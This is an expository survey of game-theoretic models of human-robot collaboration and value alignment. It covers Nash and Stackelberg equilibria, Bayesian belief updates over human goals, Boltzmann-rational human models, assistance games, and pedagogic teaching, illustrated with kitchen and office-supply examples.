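# Game-theoretic models of human-robot collaboration and value alignment under uncertainty about human preferences

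## The parts of a game between a person and a robot

Game theory is the study of decisions whose outcome depends on the actions of more than one party. Roboticists use it to model a person and a robot who act in the same space, such as a cook and a kitchen robot, a worker and a robot arm holding the same load, or a driver and a self-driving car. The robot usually starts without knowing what the person wants, so it has to learn the person's goal while acting, and the person watches the robot and adjusts. Researchers call the wider aim value alignment, which means that the robot should serve the person's actual goals.

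In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) describe a kitchen where a robot and a cook take turns, one action each, to prepare one of 30 meals, from plain oatmeal to a kale and tomato smoothie. The cook knows which meal they are preparing, but the robot knows only the list of possible meals.

This kitchen has all the parts of a game. The *players* are the cook and the robot. The *state* is everything about the shared world that matters for the next move, including which ingredients are on the table, what each pan or bowl holds, and whether the stove is on. The *actions* are moves such as fetching, pouring, mixing and cooking. A *reward* is a number that a player receives at each step, and each player tries to get the largest possible total. Control engineers often use costs instead, which a player tries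 to keep small. *Information* is what each player can observe before moving. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to everything the player might have observed. Because the moves change a shared state over many steps, this is a *dynamic game*.

In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) formulate the general problem by giving the person and the robot separate reward functions, each of which depends on the state and both players' actions. If the robot controlled both players' actions, this would be an ordinary optimisation problem, but the person is not "another actuator". The robot may not know the person's reward function. Even if it does, people do not act with perfect rationality, so their actions are still hard to predict. Even if people were perfectly rational, an exhaustive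 search for equilibria (outcomes from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone) would usually take too much computation. And even when both reward functions are identical, there are often several equilibria, and the players have no way to know which one to aim for.

### Why a forecast of the person is not enough

What a person does depends partly on what the robot does. This causes problems if the robot simplifies its planning by forecasting the person's actions and treating the forecast as fixed. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, describe two such problems using an intersection with two cars and a pedestrian. The planner can never find a manoeuvre that works because others will react to it, such as edging forward so that another car makes room. It can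 also rely too much on the forecast. If it predicts that the pedestrian will step out of the way, the car may drive on as if the pedestrian had already moved.

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* that when a robot changes its plan in response to a forecast of a person's behavior, the new plan may make the forecast wrong. The robot therefore has to predict and plan together, and a game is a way to write down both at once.

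Forecast-then-plan is still in use. *NavThinker* (2026), which presents a system for robots that move among pedestrians, criticizes many planners for taking their forecasts from a separately trained predictor and treating them as given. The approach persists mostly because games take much more computation to solve than single-agent planning problems, for which good methods exist. This is less of an obstacle for small games. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues solved their simulated intersection in under a quarter of a second, though their method looks only for a local solution and is not guaranteed to find one from every starting point.

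### Whose reward, and what kind of time

Readers often confuse two distinctions in this literature, the first of which concerns rewards. In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same reward, as when a cook and a robot both want the same meal finished quickly. In a *general-sum game*, each player has its own reward, so their interests may partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two drivers both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. The extreme case is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

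The other distinction is between discrete and continuous time. In a discrete dynamic game, the state x changes in steps according to x(t+1) = f(x(t), a, b), where a and b are the two players' actions. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) models five cars on a highway this way. In a *differential game*, time is continuous and the state follows a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, a, b). This suits a human hand and a robot arm pushing continuously on the same object.

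All four combinations are possible:

| | Discrete steps | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| **Common payoff** | Cooking one meal in turns | Carrying a table, with one shared cost |
| **General-sum** | Cars on a highway, modelled step by step | Cars and a pedestrian at an intersection |

According to *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019), researchers first studied differential games in purely competitive settings such as pursuit and evasion, so the name still suggests a contest. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (2022) credits the mathematician Isaacs with introducing differential games and gives "dynamic games" as another name for them. In practice, continuous-time and discrete-time games differ little because computers work in steps. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, for example, state their game in continuous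 time and then solve it in discrete time.

### Best responses and equilibria

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small payoff table that is enough to define the main solution concepts. The rows and columns in the original are abstract, but the numbers fit a dispute over a kitchen knife. Suppose the robot's reward is 2 if the person chops the vegetables, plus 1 if the robot keeps the good knife for its own work. The person's reward is 1 for a job that suits the tools at hand and 0 otherwise. Each cell gives the robot's reward, then the person's.

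| | Person washes lettuce | Person chops |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot keeps the knife** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Robot hands the knife over** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A *best response* is the policy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given policy of the other player. The person's best response is to wash lettuce if the robot keeps the knife (a payoff of 1 rather than 0) and to chop if the robot hands it over. The robot gets a higher payoff by keeping the knife whatever the person does (1 rather than 0, or 3 rather than 2).

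A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. This game has only one, in which the robot keeps the knife, the person washes lettuce, and both get 1. The outcome is stable but not especially good. If the robot handed over the knife and the person chopped, the robot would get 2 and the person would be no worse off.

The players can reach that better cell if the robot moves first and cannot take its move back. The robot hands over the knife, the person sees this and chops, and the rewards are 2 and 1. This is the *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the solution when one player commits and the other responds. Conitzer stresses that the commitment must be absolute and that the follower must see it. Announcing the move is not enough, because the robot would get 3 instead of 2 by going back on its word, and the person can work that out.

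Commitment favours the leader, the player who commits. Conitzer also lets the leader commit to a probability for each action. If the robot commits to handing over the knife 51% of the time, and the person must choose before seeing what the robot does, chopping is still the person's best response. The robot's average payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49, while the person's drops from 1 to 0.51.

Planners for self-driving cars often use a Stackelberg game. As *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it, the robot works out the person's best response to each plan it might follow, then picks the plan with the best outcome for itself. This nests one optimisation inside another, which takes a lot of computation. It also assumes that the person responds to the robot's plan, although another driver sees only how the car moves.

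In a game with many steps, an equilibrium also depends on what the players can see during play. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) describes the two extremes. Under *open-loop* information, each player sees only the starting state and chooses a whole sequence of actions in advance. Under *feedback* information, each player sees the current state at every step and can react to it. Feedback is closer to how people behave, but Jain and colleagues note that most work computes open-loop equilibria because they are easier to find. Robots partly compensate by solving the game again every few moments from the current state.

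### What the robot believes

Models usually represent an unknown goal with a *reward parameter*, θ, which specifies what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. In the kitchen, θ is the recipe; for a driver, it might be a target lane or a preferred speed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) built θ into a common-payoff game now known as the assistance game.

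The robot's *belief* is its probability distribution over the possible values of θ. After each action by the person, the robot revises this belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each θ by the chance that a person with that θ would have acted this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In an example with made-up probabilities, a robot starts out believing that a person is equally likely to be making salad or stew. The person first fetches a tomato, which both recipes need. If the chance of that is 20% under either recipe, the robot's belief stays at 50%. The person then puts kale in the bowl, which has an 80% chance under salad and a 10% chance under stew. The probability of salad rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 89%. Next the person reaches for the oil, which has a 60% chance under salad and a 20% chance under stew, and the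 probability of salad rises to 96%.

An action is informative about a person's goal only if people with other goals would be unlikely to take it. Ghose and colleagues build their planner on this idea. When salad and stew are both still possible, their robot finishes fetching the ingredients, which helps with either dish, and lets the cook put the kale in the pan or the bowl. An average meal takes 18.7 steps if nobody makes a mistake. In simulation, their method added 0.70 steps, compared with 7.02 to 11.0 for three other methods. However, the simulated cooks always followed a valid recipe, and real cooks may not. The tests on a physical robot were two case studies with one of the researchers as the cook.

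A robot could skip the probabilities and keep only its best estimate, but it may then act differently from a robot with a belief when a mistake would be serious. Suppose that pouring dressing over the vegetables now saves one step if the dish is a salad and adds twenty if it is a stew. At 89% salad, the robot with only a best estimate pours, while the robot with a belief calculates an expected loss of about 1.3 steps and waits. At 96%, pouring has a small expected saving, so both robots pour.

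*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. In an *inverse game*, the task is to infer the objectives of several players from their observed interaction. Standard methods for inverse games return one best-fitting θ. *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that has just entered an intersection. A standard method may predict with high confidence that the car will go straight, whereas an experienced driver would allow for a left turn. In the paper's simulations, a robot with a single estimate made this mistake and collided. Planners that used a belief with two peaks, one for each likely goal, were safer and no less efficient, although the gap was smaller in a second, easier scenario. Exact belief updates over a continuous range of objectives are intractable,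 so these systems approximate them.

A robot that plans with a belief is solving a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent receives observations that give partial information about the hidden part of the state, updates its belief, and chooses actions for their expected total reward. An action can therefore be worth taking for what it reveals. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), for example, the hidden part is whether the person's trust in the robot is high or low, the observations are the person's actions, and the robot decides when to ask for assistance.

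A POMDP can include a person as part of the environment, with a fixed rule for responding to the robot. In a game, the person also chooses a policy, and may take the robot into account when choosing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as crucial, because only a person who chooses a policy can have a reason to teach the robot.

### The rule that stands in for the person

Bayes' rule needs the chance of each action under each goal, and those chances have to come from a *human model*, the rule by which the robot predicts what a person will do. The most common one is *Boltzmann rationality*. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses action a with probability

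P(a) = exp(β × value of a) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If two options are worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and 99.3% at β = 5. These percentages depend only on the difference in value, so they are the same for options worth 10 and 9.

The β a robot assumes determines how quickly it becomes confident about what a person wants. Suppose that putting kale in the bowl is worth 1 to someone making salad and 0 to someone making stew, and that putting it in the pan is worth 0 and 1 respectively. A robot that initially considers the two dishes equally likely, then sees one piece of kale go into the bowl, raises its probability of salad to 73% with β = 1 and to 99.3% with β = 5. A robot that overestimates the person's reliability will become very confident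 in the wrong dish after one mistake. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which studies AI systems that learn from people's comparisons of their outputs, proposes a lower β wherever cognitive biases are likely to distort judgment.

Human models fall into two families. *Utility-based accounts* hold that people choose by value under a reward function, either exactly or with random error. *Cognitive models* start from findings about perception, memory, risk, limited foresight or reasoning about other minds. Prospect theory, for example, treats gains and losses differently and lets people distort probabilities. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe the trade-off for engineers. Expected utility theory applies to any new situation once the engineer knows the utilities, but it describes people falsely.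 The long list of known heuristics and biases is more accurate about particular situations, but it is hard to tell which will matter in a new one.

Cognitive and utility-based models both use the Boltzmann rule. *LESS is More* (2020) traces it to Luce's choice axiom in mathematical psychology, which roboticists later adopted as a model of "noisily-rational" behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it from a person who settles for a good enough result, with a lower β the further below the best the person is willing to settle. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts its use in explaining bets, attention to adverts and decisions in the brain. Ho and Griffiths put expected utility and prospect theory into the same exponential formula and change only how it weights the probabilities. Whether a model is cognitive or utility-based therefore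 depends on what goes into the exponent rather than on the formula itself.

The rule cannot represent a consistent mistake on its own. For any β above zero, the person is more likely to choose the option with the higher value. If a bias leads someone to take the worse option 70% of the time, no such β will fit, and a robot that relies on the rule will conclude that the person prefers that option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the rule also does not model learning, because with a fixed β, a person who is still finding out what they like looks the same as one who will always be careless.

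In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue for richer models on these grounds but acknowledge the difficulties. A hand-written list of biases may leave out an important one. If a robot tries to learn the biases and preferences together, several explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well, including the absurd one that the person is working against their own wishes.

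## Paperclips and staples: a game in which only the person knows the goal

Suppose a robot watches a person make coffee and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer that the person likes coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws in this approach. If the robot adopts the person's reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. The demonstration also teaches the robot too little, because someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows it where the spare supplies are, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

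The assistance game changes both players' incentives. The robot shares the person's reward, so it gains when the person has coffee. The person gains whenever the robot does well, so teaching it can be worthwhile even if that takes extra effort.

### The rules of the game

An assistance game has eight parts, M = ⟨S, {A, B}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the world.
- A is the set of actions open to the person, and B is the set open to the robot.
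- T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the current state is s, the person does a and the robot does b.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. The person has one of them, θ, which never changes.
- R(s, a, b; θ) is the reward, which is the same for both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and reward parameter.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now.

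Play begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state, act, and see what the other did. The robot's policy can use only this history of states and actions, so the robot cannot infer θ from the reward it has received. The optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. The reward has no separate term for teaching by the person or learning by the robot, but both can happen because they raise the shared total.

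### An older model, with the person as part of the environment

Work on robots that infer a hidden goal predates the assistance game. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) and Fern and Tadepalli's *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* both use a hidden-goal Markov decision process. Much like the assistance game, this model has states, actions for both parties, a shared reward and a set of possible goals. But it also includes a fixed policy for the person, which gives the probability of each action in each state under each goal. The person does not have to act optimally, but is "oblivious to the presence and beliefs of the assistant".

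This is enough to build a useful assistant. Fern and colleagues tested theirs on 12 computer science students in two simple computer games. In one, the student crossed a grid of rooms to fetch wood, food or gold while the assistant opened doors. Two versions of the assistant saved 51% and 55% of the actions that a perfect player would have needed alone. Opening doors at random would have saved about 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the other game, set in a kitchen with eight recipes, the two versions saved 54% and 64%. Later systems use the same approach. In *NOPA* (2023), a home assistant chooses actions by the probability that they achieve the person's goal, minus a penalty for taking them.

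The hidden-goal model has no room for a person who teaches the robot. A small example shows how much difference teaching can make.

### Two items, then ninety

A person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees this and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely.

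Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start with a person who ignores the robot and gets the most reward from the first move. They call this *demonstration by expert*. Such a person makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5.

Now suppose the robot expects this behaviour. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 on average, while 50 paperclips and 50 staples are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips by the same reasoning. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, while 90 of either item would be worth 45.

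A person who knows how the robot will respond is really choosing between three totals:

| Person makes | Robot makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The robot still makes the more valuable mix, even though it wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5.

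Hadfield-Menell (2021) gives the full solution in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. Making one of each is better than making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 (about 0.446). It is better than making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ < 51/92 (about 0.554). The person's best policy is therefore to make one of each when θ is between these thresholds.

The robot has no reason to change its replies once the person adopts this policy. One of each now means that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, but the average is still 0.5, so 50 of each is still the best reply. The two policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

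Teaching raises the average total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.27, because about one person in nine has a θ between the thresholds. For someone with a θ very close to 0.5, though, it adds almost 5 to a total of 46.

### What the theorems add

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve because each player may have to reason about what the other has seen and what the other believes in turn. General methods take doubly exponential time, which makes them infeasible even for fairly small problems. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information.

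Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "make two staples if θ is below 0.446". The person privately applies the rule to the true θ. This turns the game into a POMDP, with the coordinator as its only decision-maker. For every pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same expected reward. The number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ.

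As a result, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. The belief is a *sufficient statistic*, so the robot can forget the history behind it once it has updated the belief. But the correct update depends on the person's whole policy, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises. In the office example, if the person chooses one paperclip and one staple, the robot should infer a preference of exactly 0.5 if the person is acting as an expert, but between 0.446 and 0.554 if the person is acting as a teacher.

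The coordinator has far more options than either player, because a rule must specify an action for every θ. With three actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to consider at a single step. The next section, on the cooking game, describes a faster method that avoids this search.

Two further theorems concern *apprenticeship*, in which the robot first learns from the person and then works alone. Once alone, it gets no more information about θ, and its best policy is to act as if θ equaled the average of its belief. In the office, the reward formula makes the expected value of p paperclips and q staples equal to p times the average θ plus q times one minus that average, so the spread of the belief makes no difference.

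The last theorem, proved by the office example, states that demonstration by expert is not always the person's best response to a robot that expects it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to an expert demonstrator, but once the robot uses it, the person can do better by behaving differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the robot's assumption that they are demonstrating as experts.

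### Teaching a robot to navigate

To see whether this matters in a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot on a grid. Each square's reward depended on how close it was to several landmarks, and θ gave each landmark's weight, positive or negative. For the first half of the game, a simulated person steered the robot. For the second half, the robot started from a random square and moved by itself, using the weights it had inferred.

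The expert version of the person collected as much reward as possible while steering. The teaching version chose the path τ that maximised

θ · φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) measures how much the path is exposed to each landmark, and φ_θ is the average exposure the robot would expect from a person with the true θ. The first term rewards a good path, the second penalises a misleading one, and η sets the balance between them. In one example with two areas of high reward, the expert went straight to the better area and stayed there, while the teacher visited both.

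The researchers compared the two on 500 random values of θ with 3 landmarks, and again with 10. Their main measure was *regret*, the reward that the robot lost by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages:

| Landmarks | Demonstration | Regret | Distance between inferred and true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Teaching | 0.2 | 1.0 |
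| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Teaching | 4.3 | 13.3 |

With 10 landmarks, teaching cut regret by almost three quarters, even though the inferred rewards were nearly as far from the true ones as before. The robot apparently learned where to go without learning what every square was worth. The gains were much larger than in the office, but the simulated teacher, unlike any real user, knew exactly how the robot would interpret each path.

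A follow-up varied β, which sets how reliable the robot assumes the person to be. Teaching worked best at an intermediate value. If β is close to zero, the robot treats every path as random and learns nothing from it. The robot expects only perfect paths when β is very high, but many values of θ share the same perfect path, so the teacher cannot show the robot which value is right.

### When the assumptions fail

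The game assumes that both players know the distribution from which θ comes. Fern and colleagues work out the effect of a wrong distribution in a setting where the person can ignore an unhelpful offer without penalty. Their assistant always offers the action that suits the most probable remaining goals, and every rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, it makes at most three wrong offers. If it starts out giving the true goal a probability of only 1 in 1,000, it may make up to nine, and if it gives the true goal zero probability, the number of wrong offers has no limit.

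Mistakes in the office are more serious. Suppose the robot is sure that θ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but the person's θ is really 0.1. The person makes two staples. The robot now puts θ between 0.4 and 0.5, with an average of 0.45, and calculates that 90 staples are worth 49.5 and 50 of each are worth 50. It makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to the person, when 90 staples would have been worth 81. Further demonstrations would not help, because the robot gave the true θ a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports a similar problem with robots that follow a person's orders, which can go on making mistakes indefinitely if their model leaves out something the person cares about.

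The game also assumes that θ stays the same. If it changes, the evidence the robot has already collected counts against the new value. For example, suppose each action is four times as likely under the person's current goal as under the alternative. After five actions, the robot's odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the current goal. If the person then changes their mind, it takes five more actions to bring the odds back to even. Fern and colleagues draw a new goal at the start of each task, so the goal can change between tasks but not during one. They list changing intentions among the things practical systems will need to handle.

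People may also not know what they want. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of someone who has one hot drink a day and does not yet know whether they prefer coffee or tea. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, minus 0.1 if the person makes it themselves. A robot that watches the first day's choice and then copies it forever gives the person an average of 0.5 a day, because that choice was a guess. Without the robot, the person would get 0.9 a day after trying the drinks. The best robot makes a drink on the first day so that the person can learn which they prefer, watches what they make on the second, and makes that drink from then on, which gives them 1 a day.

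In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study this problem with four options whose payoffs the person has to discover. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which one to take, and only the person sees the reward. The researchers simulated people who learned in five different ways. A robot with the correct model of how the person learned helped in four of the five cases. A robot that assumed the person already knew the best option did worse than no robot in four.

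The simulated person who was easiest to help repeated any choice that had just been rewarded and switched after any that had not. This is a poor strategy for someone alone, but the robot could infer from each suggestion whether the last choice had been rewarded. With the robot's help, this person's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. The experiment included no real people, so it does not show which of these strategies people use.

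The optimal pair of policies is the best the two players can do if they agree on everything before the person sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person in this way. Without an agreement, the players may fail to communicate even when they could. In an example from the thesis, a person demonstrates a route in a place with no lava, and the robot will later have to choose whether to go somewhere with lava. Some people like lava and others dislike it, but their tastes are otherwise the same. Several routes are equally good, so the person could use the choice of route as a signal. But if the person chooses at random and the robot ignores the choice, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, and the robot has to guess whether the person likes lava. Even if both want to use a signal, they may disagree about what each route means.

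The office example doesn't show this difficulty because the robot's best replies are the same for an expert and for a teacher. In games where they differ, the robot has to decide which kind of person to expect. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a *literal robot*, which interprets people as if they were acting alone, with a *pragmatic robot*, which expects them to teach. They prove that in any common-payoff game, a literal robot with a person who teaches does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a person who does not. The person who teaches has adapted to the literal robot, so this pair does at least as well as a literal robot with someone who does not teach. The literal robot is already the best response to someone who does not teach, so a pragmatic robot cannot do better with that person.

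Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with safe and dangerous colours. Some earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned a bonus for what a learner scored after seeing their demonstration. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot was slightly more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that the standard model of teaching was the better description for only 70% of these teachers. In simulation, that mixture reduced the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways.

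## Cooking a meal: a person who teaches and a robot that expects it

A cook who has just switched on a kitchen robot has not agreed on a pair of policies with it. The robot needs a belief about which meal the cook wants. To predict the robot, the cook needs a belief about the robot's belief. The robot then needs a belief about the cook's belief, and so on with no natural end.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, end the chain with an idea from research on human teaching. They look for a pair of strategies in which the cook acts in the way that works best given how the robot interprets actions, and the robot interprets those actions correctly given how the cook acts. They call this a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium because it pairs a pragmatic robot with a *pedagogic* cook, who considers what the robot will learn from each action.

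### How a teacher and a learner come to fit each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) worked out the idea in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, using a game in which a teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points as inside or outside it. A learner sees only the points and has to guess the rectangle. Two rules describe the players:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

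P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here h is the concept, d is the set of examples, and ∝ means "proportional to". The first rule makes a teacher more likely to choose examples that lead the learner to the right concept, and α sets how strong this tendency is. The second is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows that the teacher chose the examples to help.

Each rule depends on the other, so neither can be worked out first. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who isn't trying to help, work out what a learner would conclude, work out how a teacher would teach that learner, and repeat until the rules stop changing, at what is called a *fixed point*.

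Suppose a cook is equally likely to want tomato soup or a sandwich, and α is 1. Bread, meat and tomatoes are useful for the soup, but only bread and meat for the sandwich. A cook who isn't teaching starts with a useful ingredient chosen at random.

| | Chance that a soup cook starts with tomatoes | Learner's probability of a sandwich after seeing bread |
|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 33% | 60% |
| After one round | 56% | 69% |
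| After two rounds | 62% | 72% |
| Fixed point | 67% | 75% |

People making a sandwich behave the same way throughout. Picking up bread becomes stronger evidence that someone is making a sandwich only because a person making soup would probably have picked up the tomatoes instead.

Shafto and colleagues tested their model on 73 students. After adjustment for area, 87% of the points that student teachers placed inside a rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of the points they placed outside were close to its edge, as the model predicts. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not. The researchers stress that the model describes the result of the reasoning, which people may reach without going through the rounds in their heads.

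### The four equations

Fisac and colleagues model cooking as a game in which the cook wants dinner and values a well-informed robot only as a means to it. They therefore replace the learner's probability of the right answer with the value of the whole game. Let s be the state of the kitchen, μ the robot's belief about the recipe, a the cook's action and b the robot's action. Then Q(s, μ, a, b; θ) is the total reward the team can expect from this point on if the recipe is θ and the players take these actions.

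The first equation is the cook's noisy choice:

P(a | s, μ, b; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, μ, a, b; θ))

This is the Boltzmann rule, except that the value of an action now also depends on the robot's belief. Fisac and colleagues assume that the cook can work out this belief, and they use the rule's noise to account for any errors. They also assume that the cook sees the robot's action before choosing, since people can usually tell what a robot is about to do from the start of its movement.

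The second is the robot's update, which is Bayes' rule with the first equation supplying the chance of each action:

μ′(θ) ∝ P(a | s, μ, b; θ) × μ(θ)

The third is the robot's action. The robot has no noise, so it takes the b that maximises

Σ Q(s, μ, a, b; θ) × P(a | s, μ, b; θ) × μ(θ),

where the sum covers every recipe and every response the cook might make.

The fourth is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of acting now in terms of the value of the next step:

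Q(s, μ, a, b; θ) = R(s, a, b; θ) + γ × E[Q(s′, μ′, a′, b′; θ)]

E is the average over what might happen next, and a prime marks the next step. The robot uses the third equation to choose b′, and the cook uses the first to choose a′.

To find Q, the planner needs the robot's next belief μ′, which depends on how likely the cook was to take the action under each recipe, and that likelihood depends on Q. This circularity doesn't arise in an ordinary POMDP, where the chance of each observation is fixed in advance and a planner can update beliefs without knowing any values. Fisac and colleagues solve the game backwards from its last step, and at each earlier step they look for values and interpretations of the cook's actions that agree with each other. As in the rectangle game, more than one such combination may exist.

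### Soup or salad

Fisac and colleagues tried this in *ChefWorld*, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. The team gets a reward only for making the right meal, and the human does not tell the robot which meal that is.

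In their example, the cook wants soup, but the robot initially believes that they want salad. Every step the cook can take towards the soup, such as chopping tomatoes or slicing bread, is also a step towards the salad, so it is hard for the cook to show which one they want. In the second turn, the cook waits. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, concludes that the cook wants soup, and helps to finish it. A literal robot that sees the same actions never works out the recipe.

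A made-up example shows why. Suppose the robot puts the chance of soup at 10%, β is 5, and the cook can either add spinach or wait. The literal robot assumes that the cook acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. A salad cook would then lose nothing by waiting, because the robot would add the spinach itself. If both actions have a value of 0.9 for a salad cook, the robot expects that cook to wait half the time. For a soup cook, adding spinach has a value of 0 and waiting has a value of 0.9, so the robot expects that cook to wait 99% of the time. After seeing the cook wait, the literal robot raises the probability of soup to only 18%.

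The pragmatic robot assumes that the cook knows how it will interpret the wait. Waiting would lead the robot to make soup, so it might be worth only 0.2 to a salad cook, who would do it 3% of the time. The probability that a waiting cook wants soup therefore rises to 79%. The value of 0.2 depends on the robot taking waiting as a sign of soup, and that interpretation depends in turn on the value being low.

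Fisac and colleagues then simulated games with four recipes, all equally likely at the start. They compared the equilibrium with standard inverse reinforcement learning from an expert cook. The table shows how often the team cooked the right meal.

| Simulated cook | Inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
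| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the cook's actions are so noisy that neither method does much better than picking a recipe at random. At β = 2.5, the equilibrium does about as well as inverse reinforcement learning does with a perfect cook. No human subjects took part, and the robot interpreted the simulated cook's actions using the same rule that generated them. The comparison also changes both players at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the cook's teaching and how much from the robot's expecting it.

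### A faster way to plan

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) provides the faster solver that larger kitchens need. At every step, the coordinator from the previous section chooses among |A|^|Θ| × |B| combinations of a rule for the cook and a robot action, where |A| is the number of actions available to the cook, |B| the number available to the robot, and |Θ| the number of recipes. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, including doing nothing. Four recipes then give 3⁴ × 3 = 243 options, and every further recipe triples the number.

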